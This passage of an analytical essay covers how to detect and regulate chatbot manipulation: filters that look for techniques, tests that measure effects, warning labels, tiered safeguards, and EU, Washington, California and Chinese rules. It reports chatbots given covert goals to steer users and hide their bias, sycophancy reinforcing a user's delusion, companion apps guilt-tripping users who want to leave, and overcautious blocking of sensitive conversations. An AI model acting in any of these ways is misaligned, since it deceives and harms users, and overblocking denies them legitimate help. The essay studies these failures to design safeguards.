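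A technique filter would thus rate one model as more than three times as manipulative as the other, while an effect test on policy would show them to be about equally influential. The filter would also flag nothing in 91% of the replies from a model that was covertly steering people. Checking whole conversations would help somewhat. If cues occurred at random, about 37% of five-reply conversations with that model would contain at least one cue, compared with 84% for the model instructed to manipulate.

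A non-significant difference doesn't prove that manipulative tactics add nothing, and results differed outside policy. In the investment task, the instruction to manipulate led more people to strengthen their existing view, but not significantly more to reverse it or invest their bonus. In the health task, it led more people to reverse their preference. Without the instruction, the model strengthened health preferences less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's health safeguards may have made it duller to talk to, and that the cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing.

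Results also varied by country, with those from India differing significantly from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on their opinions about policy and health, even though the conversations strengthened their beliefs less. A company that measured only how its model affected British users' beliefs could easily underestimate how it affected Indian users' behaviour.

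People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the model may have resorted to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. Still, a filter that focused on fear and guilt could miss the tactics that do more to change minds.

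Neither check can replace the other, because a technique check can detect a failed attempt to undermine someone's reasoning, which an effect check would miss, and an effect check can detect a model that uses polite, well-phrased language to steer people towards a hidden goal. Both models in the experiments had a covert goal, so the results are of limited use for estimating false alarms. They don't show how often an ordinary assistant uses such cues or how much it influences people.

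### What counts as a good effect?

An effect test also needs a standard for which changes are good. Akbulut and colleagues measured movement towards the model's goal, which would count a successful correction as successful manipulation. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx warned that rewarding models for leaving people's views alone could entrench false beliefs. Their *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes one such standard, which compares a model's influence with that of democratic deliberation.

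Their benchmark uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts with opposing views, and then give their opinions again. The idea is that people who disagree about taxes might still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about them. If talking to a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as the poll did, that is some evidence that the chatbot's influence is benign.

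Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics and the rest discussed travel. The models had no instruction to persuade anyone, so the study is closer to ordinary use than most persuasion experiments.

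About 44% of those who discussed a poll topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average change on each proposal was positively associated with the average change in the polls, for both political and chatbot questions. Conversations about travel showed no such association. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

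The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans about 0.3 points closer on a ten-point scale, but the chatbots didn't narrow the gap. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain the difference from the polls, since a flattering model reinforces people's existing views, but they didn't test this.

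The benchmark's main score could miss this because it is based on the average opinion. If a sycophantic model moved half its users one point to the left and half one point to the right, the average would stay the same. A company would need to look at the spread of opinions as well. The score also doesn't measure how a model changes opinions, so a chatbot that used guilt to win support for solar power would score well if deliberation had also raised support for it.

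Hewitt and colleagues raise several objections of their own. The polls aren't perfectly neutral, because somebody has to choose what goes into the briefings. The ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model might even influence people better than a poll does, for example by supplying a fact that the briefing omitted, and the benchmark would penalise that improvement. The researchers therefore advise against training models to match the polls and recommend investigating each large difference individually.

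With those limits, the benchmark is useful for detecting a political lean across many users. It is of little use for companion apps, shopping or delusions, because no citizens' panel has deliberated on the questions those cases raise, such as whether a particular man has discovered a new kind of mathematics.

### Warning users instead of blocking replies

When there is some evidence of manipulation but not enough to justify blocking a reply, a safeguard can show the reply with a warning. In the best case, this protects users from manipulation and lets them keep whatever is useful in the reply.

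*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For example, when someone asked about managing money, the goal was to push them towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface also tagged manipulative replies and let users open an explanation that highlighted the wording, named the tactic and identified the hidden goal.

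Beliefs moved towards the chatbot's goal by an average of 3.3 points out of 100 with the warnings and 15.3 points without them. The interface produced this 78% reduction without giving users instructions on how to respond. Most people didn't confront the chatbot. Users who saw the warnings offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged what the chatbot said about six times as often as they questioned its motives.

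However, the warnings came directly from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, naming the tactic and hidden goal it would use, so the interface didn't have to detect anything. The researchers also tried a language-model classifier that read only the conversation, but its agreement with human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The two annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The 78% reduction is therefore what warnings might achieve with an almost perfect detector. If a detector caught half of the manipulative conversations, the average shift would be about 9.3 points, assuming that people in the missed conversations shifted as much as those without warnings.

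The experiment also didn't test false alarms. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results don't show what happens when the interface puts a warning on honest advice. A smoker who sees a warning about emotional pressure might ignore a coach who was helping.

The closest evidence comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some participants saw no label, some saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

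| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying it was AI | 13.1 |
| That label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the instructions cut the shift roughly in half. If the chatbot's arguments were good, this disclosure deprived people of about half the benefit. It also made participants view the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support harsher penalties for the campaign, which could deter a health service from being open about a chatbot that promotes vaccination.

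This chatbot wasn't an honest assistant either, because its instructions told it to conceal its aim. People may have been reacting more to the concealment than to the attempt to persuade them, and the experiment can't separate the two. In *Just the Facts*, the AI kept most of its effect on conspiracy believers even when they were told it would try to change their minds. An honest persuader may therefore lose much less influence by being open about its aim than a secretive one loses by being exposed. An experiment that put mistaken warnings on an assistant with nothing to hide would settle this. It would also measure the harm of a false alarm, which a company needs to know to decide when to warn people.

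### When warnings don't protect people

Warnings have been much less effective against sycophancy. In a study by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this could damage relationships and well-being.

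Both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective, but neither reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The study was large enough to make a substantial benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept the warning in general while assuming it doesn't apply to them. People may also still feel understood when they know the chatbot flatters everyone, and the warnings didn't reduce that feeling.

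*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a similarly weak effect for labels on advertising. Participants chose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, and the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of those using the search engine, which put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label to each promoted book lowered the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant change.

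Salvi and colleagues also told some chatbots to hide what they were doing. This made the chatbots less persuasive, at 40.7%, but made their bias much harder to notice. People identified the promoted books with an average accuracy of 9.5%, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. These chatbots still steered far more people to sponsored books than the search engine did.

It isn't clear why some warnings worked and others didn't. Those in the DISARM experiment pointed to a specific phrase and explained what it was for, while the sycophancy banner was a general caution. But the e-book labels were specific too. Perhaps people saw little reason to resist a book that looked interesting, whereas a hidden push towards risky investments was plainly against their interests. A company can't assume that a warning that works for financial advice will work for flattery, and would have to test each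 one.

Disclosure can also backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, found that disclaimers about AI errors did not substantially reduce trust, and suggests that admitting limitations can make a system look more honest and therefore more reliable.

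Even a good warning may become less effective when repeated. Research on computer security has found that people stop noticing warnings they see often, and some people who tried an early version of the DISARM interface worried that repeated interruptions would be a burden. The final version therefore interrupts only once. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect of their disclosure might weaken with repeated exposure. Neither experiment followed people long enough to test this.

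Fatigue would be worse with a detector whose warnings are usually wrong. If 1% of replies were manipulative, about 24 in every 25 warnings from the GPT-4.1 judge described earlier would be on legitimate replies. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who never found out the right answers were as easily persuaded by a model that had always been wrong as by one that had always been right. Users who can't tell whether advice is good would also struggle to tell which warnings to believe, and may end up ignoring all of them or distrusting everything.

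### When is a warning better than a block?

A warning is a compromise. It prevents only some of the harm from manipulation, but when it is mistaken, it destroys only some of the benefit of legitimate persuasion. Suppose that a correct warning prevents 78% of the harm, as in the DISARM experiment, and that a mistaken one destroys half of the benefit, as revealing the chatbot's instructions might. If a missed manipulation is 20 times as bad as a wrong block, and p is the probability that a reply is manipulative, the expected costs are:

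- Let the reply through: 20 × p
- Show it with a warning: 0.22 × 20 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p)
- Block it: 1 − p

Letting the reply through minimizes expected loss when p is below about 3%, a warning does so between 3% and 10%, and a block does so above that. Without warnings, the company would start blocking at about 5%. Warnings therefore let it wait for twice that probability before blocking, while protecting some users when p is between about 3% and 5%, where it would otherwise have let the reply through.

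The percentages come from different experiments and depend on the assumed costs, but one condition applies more generally. A warning can be the best response only if it prevents a larger share of the harm from manipulation than it destroys of the benefit from legitimate persuasion. The warnings about sycophancy probably fail this test because they prevented little or none of the harm. A company worried about flattery therefore has to change what the model says.

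When people tire of warnings and start ignoring them, correct warnings help less and mistaken ones do less harm. If fatigue halved both effects, a warning would still be best for some replies, but the company should start blocking at about 6% instead of 10%. A company that relies on warnings therefore has to keep measuring whether they work, because a blocking threshold that was right in the first month could be too lenient a year later.

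### A tiered design

A company can require stronger evidence for responses with more serious downsides. For example, it could act on weak evidence when reviewing incentives before release and monitoring effects across groups of users afterwards, but block single replies only on strong evidence.

Meeting any one criterion is a sensible reason to investigate a case, but a poor reason to block it. In the invented example, this rule flags about 44 cases for each manipulative one it finds. If an investigation is a fiftieth as bad as a wrong block, investigating them all is worthwhile even if a miss is no worse than a wrong block, provided the investigations give the right answer. The coach and the maths program would get some extra testing and then go on helping people.

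The review before release would examine what the training or business model rewards. It would have raised concerns about the companion apps and OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings, but it would miss habits a model picked up by imitation and goals added later. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues and by Salvi and colleagues, the covert goals came from instructions to finished models, not from training. A shop could likewise give a covert goal to a model that had passed its developer's review, so the shop's instructions need reviewing too.

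Monitoring groups of users could catch some of what the review misses, such as unintentionally slanted summaries, so the company should also monitor systems that pass the review. In the invented example, the review misses 20% of manipulative cases, and monitoring misses 30% of the cases the review catches. Monitoring only the systems that fail the review would therefore miss 44% of manipulative cases.

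Ruling out small effects requires very large samples. With about 500 people in each group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out only effects of more than 3.7 points. Ruling out anything larger than one point would take roughly 7,000 people per group, and the company would have to repeat this for each country and subject where the results might differ. Even then, monitoring can miss effects that cancel out, severe harm to one user in 100,000, and changes that take years, and it detects harm only after people have suffered it.

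Blocking a single reply makes sense when both its wording and its context point to manipulation. A plea not to leave is much stronger evidence when it comes just after a user has said goodbye than when it appears in a short story the user asked for. Whatever the threshold, judging replies one at a time misses manipulation that is spread over many replies that are unobjectionable on their own.

Allan Brooks's case shows that these three tiers leave a gap. A review of incentives might have predicted that some users would get too much agreement, but it couldn't have identified him. One man's delusion would not have been visible in the average effect across millions of users. Few of ChatGPT's replies to him would have justified a block if each had been filtered separately. The evidence was in ChatGPT's persistent agreement over the whole conversation.

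The design therefore needs a fourth check, on whole conversations. DISARM's interface keeps a running summary of the tactics in a conversation for the user, which a safeguard could use too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* recommends responses that become stronger as the problem gets worse, from helping users question the chatbot to helping them leave. It warns that only labeling manipulation could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. It also suggests that when a user objects, the system should drop its hidden goal or hand the conversation to a model that doesn't have one.

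Someone like Brooks may never object, so a check on conversations can't wait for the user to resist. It could have the model stop agreeing, ask how the user would test the idea, or set out the evidence against it. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that models offer several perspectives or ask questions before validating anyone. A false alarm would then do fairly little harm. A novelist whose long, enthusiastic conversation set off the check would get awkward questions about the plot and could carry on writing. The check would still miss a user who spreads the same delusion over dozens of short conversations, or over several companies' chatbots, unless someone connected them. Connecting them would mean keeping a record of the user's mental state.

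## Which errors do current laws and company policies accept?

Some laws ban manipulative AI, so companies aren't entirely free to decide how strict their safeguards should be. Lawmakers face the same trade-off when they decide how broad to make a ban.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation, one on harmful techniques and one on exploiting vulnerable people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) list four conditions for each ban, and a case must meet all four. One is that somebody markets, supplies or uses the AI system. The table shows the other three.

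| Condition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distorted behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
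| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The condition on method exempts the assistant that argues against a conspiracy belief, because openly presenting accurate evidence isn't one of the banned techniques. The condition on behaviour excludes minor influence from the ban. It covers effects on opinions and beliefs, but the effect of summaries that move readers by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale would probably be too small to count.

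Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The European Commission advises regulators to consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Brief, reversible effects may not qualify unless they happen often. In the companion-app experiment, manipulative goodbyes kept people on the app for at most about 80 extra seconds. That is hardly significant harm if it happens once, though someone who experiences it every night might have a stronger case.

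The Commission's examples don't settle how to treat an app that makes people feel guilty for leaving, which falls somewhere between them. One example of the kind of harm the ban covers is a companion that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. A companion that is merely human-like and engaging is outside the ban if it avoids other manipulative practices and isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

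The harm condition also permits manipulation that does a little harm to each of many people. The number of people affected matters, but the effect on each person must still be significant. Suppose one system does one unit of harm to each of ten million people, and another does 1,000 units to each of 100 people. The first does 100 times as much harm in total, but if one unit is below the threshold, only the second is illegal. An assistant whose slight political bias decides a close election might be legal for the same reason, since no voter need suffer physical, psychological or financial harm.

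The Commission chose this bias towards misses deliberately. It wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amount a wrong decision could cost a company is a good argument for requiring strong evidence.

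For children and other vulnerable groups, however, the Commission recommends precaution when the evidence is uncertain. Article 5(1)(b) also doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. This resembles a stricter threshold for vulnerable users, but it covers few vulnerabilities. Loneliness is excluded because anyone can be lonely, and only long-term impairments count as disabilities. A lonely adult, or a man like Allan Brooks with no history of mental illness, would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which is harder to satisfy.

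### Intent, persuasion and treatment

The EU's test is cumulative, but it doesn't require intent. The European Commission applies the phrase "purposefully manipulative" to techniques that objectively aim to undermine someone's free choice, even if no human intended this. A system may learn such techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewards manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban the same way. It also explains that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, until the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones.

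The Commission gives several examples, including a well-being chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. If this is reasonably likely to cause a heart attack or other serious harm, and the provider hasn't taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even though the provider only wanted to make people healthier. But the Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken such precautions. It is unclear whether flattery learned from thumbs-up ratings would count as incidental. A company that had never tested for sycophancy would find it harder to claim the exemption.

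The guidelines protect persuasion that is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. Consent can make even unusual methods acceptable, such as subliminal techniques in a language course whose students know about and agree to them. Medical treatment is similarly exempt if there is explicit consent and the treatment meets medical standards. The coach that frightens smokers at their own request is therefore probably allowed.

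The Commission even exempts a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. It reasons that quitting causes temporary discomfort but brings large health benefits, so significant harm is unlikely. If the smokers don't know about the technique, this is manipulation under the working definition, even though it is good for them. The EU accepts this false negative to avoid restricting health coaching.

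### Enforcement and revision so far

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). In this first annual review, most participating member states saw no need to change the list of banned practices, mainly because nobody had any experience of enforcing it yet. Just over 10% of the 547 respondents to a public consultation wanted additional bans. The Commission decided to monitor AI companions, mental-support chatbots and addictive design, and said existing bans already covered the most harmful cases.

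The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. They concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, copyright, and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes incidents at AI labs, not a manipulation case, as the first test of enforcement. Nobody can yet judge from decided cases how strictly regulators will interpret significant harm.

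On 2 December 2026, two new bans took effect under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, covering systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaks these rules if the system is meant to produce such output, or if the output is reasonably foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Regulators don't have to prove that an image distorted anyone's behaviour, which makes misses less likely. This approach works because lawmakers could describe the forbidden output in advance, and doing the same for manipulation requires a list of techniques.

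### Laws that list techniques or features

Washington State has written such a list for AI companions. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, names eight "manipulative engagement techniques":

- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use
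- imitating a romantic relationship
- simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave or cut down
- encouraging isolation from family and friends, or exclusive emotional reliance on the chatbot
- encouraging minors to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship

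The rule applies only if a technique causes the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship. It protects only minors, and only when the operator knows the user's age or has aimed the chatbot at minors. The guilt-tripping companion app would therefore break the law if its operator knew the user was 15, and no one would have to prove harm, but the same message to an adult would be legal.

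A list can also miss techniques that work better than the ones on it. In the companion-app experiment, hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say kept people longer than any show of neediness. The hint involves no simulated distress, though a court might treat it as discouraging a break. Mondaq's *Washington’s New AI Companion Chatbot Law* notes that the eight techniques are only examples, so courts could add others. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus complained that the bill left out chatbots referring to themselves in the first person, which he considers the most powerful technique. But a ban on the word "I" would apply to nearly every conversation, including helpful ones.

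The list could wrongly catch some help for teenagers. QuitBot's stop-smoking programme lasts 42 days, so it depends on people coming back. If a similar coach also built a warm relationship with a 16-year-old smoker, its daily reminders could look like prompts to return for emotional support. Its praise could also be misclassified, since motivational interviewing uses praise deliberately. An ordinary coach should be safe because the list applies only where there is an emotional relationship, but a cautious company might remove the reminders anyway.

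Lawmakers reduced this risk while drafting the bill, but accepted more misses. The original version of the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* required operators to prohibit the techniques. The final version requires "reasonable measures" to prohibit them, so an operator is less likely to break the law if a good filter misses one guilt trip.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, relies more on disclosure. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), operators must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, tell known minors that they are talking to a chatbot, and suggest a break every three hours. The law has no comparable ban on manipulative engagement techniques, so it blocks hardly any legitimate persuasion but allows most manipulation. The earlier political chatbot experiment suggests that telling people they are talking to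 an AI does little to reduce its influence.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of the country's 2026 rules on human-like AI services. The draft barred companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of human contact a design goal, which resembles an incentive or intent test. It also banned emotional traps that lead people into unreasonable decisions, and required companion services to let users leave when they asked. This would protect adults as well as children from the guilt-tripping app. But "psychological control" is vague, and a strict regulator could apply it to a coach whose purpose is to change a smoker's behaviour.

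The next table applies each set of rules to the five hypothetical cases.

| Case | EU's Article 5(1)(a) | Washington | California | China's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app that uses guilt | Caught if significant harm is likely | Caught for known minors, missed for most adults | Missed | Caught |
| Stop-smoking coach | Cleared | Probably cleared, with some risk for teenagers | Cleared | Probably cleared |
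| Assistant correcting a conspiracy belief | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Shopping assistant with a covert sales goal | Missed unless serious financial harm is likely | Missed | Missed | Probably missed unless it acts like a companion |
| Summaries that lean | Let through | Let through | Let through | Let through |

All four accept misses far more readily than wrong blocks. The Washington and California laws were never meant to cover shopping or news summaries, but other laws may fill some of the gaps. EU consumer law, for example, also covers misleading sales practices and doesn't require significant harm.

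### What the companies have promised

Companies use one kind of manipulation policy to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra precautions, and another to decide how a released model should behave.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability levels that trigger further safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. The threshold almost never leads to a wrong block, because it doesn't judge individual replies. But an assistant could flatter millions of people without reaching it. The threshold also focuses on misuse, while the worst reported cases involve users who were seeking help or companionship.

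OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. Persuasion had been one of four tracked risks in the first version, from 2023. The new version tracked only risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These risks also had to be measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

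This has some merit, because rules on behaviour can separate a good argument from a dishonest one, which a measure of persuasive power can't do. The old tests probably wouldn't have stopped the sycophantic update later that month either, because they measured how well a model could persuade people, not how readily it agreed with them.

The new standard handles gradual harm badly, though. If sycophancy set off a crisis in one in 100,000 users, as in the earlier invented example, it would cause 8,000 crises on a service with 800 million users. That might be enough people to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the framework would probably still exclude the crises because they would be spread over months and OpenAI could withdraw the model.

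The behaviour policies cover much more. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and refusing to engage with controversial topics, so some wrong blocks count as a form of influence. A separate rule prohibits sycophancy, so OpenAI doesn't need to show that a model flatters anyone on purpose.

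Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. This should permit a frightening but true warning about lung cancer. The constitution forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A business that builds on Claude can't order it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful reply isn't automatically safe.

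As written, both policies would classify the companion app, the coach and the conspiracy case correctly. They are less help with slanted summaries, because a model can't avoid a slant that neither it nor its developer has detected. A written rule also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since OpenAI already had one against sycophancy when it released its flattering update.

### Who pays for each error?

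The EU's fines and Washington's penalties both punish missed manipulation. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that individuals can also sue under the Washington law. The families and users who have sued OpenAI are also complaining about missed manipulation. None of these laws offers anything to a smoker whose assistant dropped the subject of quitting. The smoker bears most of that harm, and the company loses at most some goodwill or a subscription.

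This seems to imply that companies will block too much. But what matters is the share of each cost that the company itself pays:

Company's cost ratio = true cost ratio × (share of a miss that it pays ÷ share of a wrong block that it pays)

Suppose a missed manipulation is 20 times as bad for society as a wrong block, and the company pays 5% of the cost of each wrong block. If a miss is likely to end in court, the company might pay 30% of the cost of the miss. A miss then costs the company 120 times as much as a wrong block, so it should flag anything with more than a 0.8% chance of being manipulative. The right threshold for society would be about 4.8%.

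Now suppose the safeguard misses flattery, which the user enjoys and never reports, and the company bears only 1% of the harm. For the company, a miss is then only four times as bad as a false alarm, so it should flag a reply only if the chance of manipulation is above 20%. If flattery also keeps people subscribed, the company may prefer not to look for it at all.

The same company can therefore block too much in one area and too little in another. It has reason to be overcautious about suicide and self-harm, where a transcript can become evidence, and too relaxed about flattery and emotional dependence. Two examples fit this pattern. OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's handling of sensitive conversations within weeks of the Raine family's lawsuit, then conceded that it had gone too far. Five companion apps responded to more than a third of goodbyes with manipulation. These examples don't prove that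 liability was the cause, and publicity may have mattered as much as the lawsuit.

Legal advice can push companies towards the first error. *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, a summary of the Washington law by the law firm Fisher Phillips, says the law prohibits companions from discussing suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The law is narrower. It requires companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services, and to take reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it. A company that followed the summary could end a supportive conversation that the law allows.

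Large fines may still be too unlikely to prevent the second error. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and earns €200 million a year from a manipulative feature. The maximum EU fine would be €1.4 billion, so the feature would be profitable on average unless the chance of that fine exceeded about 14% a year. The company might reasonably think the chance is lower while no regulator has brought a public case, though a lawsuit or scandal would add to the cost.

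Washington's law also gives companies a reason not to learn how old their users are. According to Mondaq, operators have no duty to check, and the law doesn't define what it means to know that someone is a minor. A company that estimates ages, as OpenAI does, may have to protect every teenager it identifies, while a competitor that doesn't check could claim not to know. Courts may reject that claim if a user has mentioned being in ninth grade.

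Both the EU and Washington State give companies credit for taking precautions, but neither requires them to show how often those precautions block something useful. From 2027, companies that offer AI companions in Washington must publish how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. They don't have to report how many of those users were in crisis, or how many people in crisis received no referral, so a company's published figure could double because its detector wrongly flagged more users.
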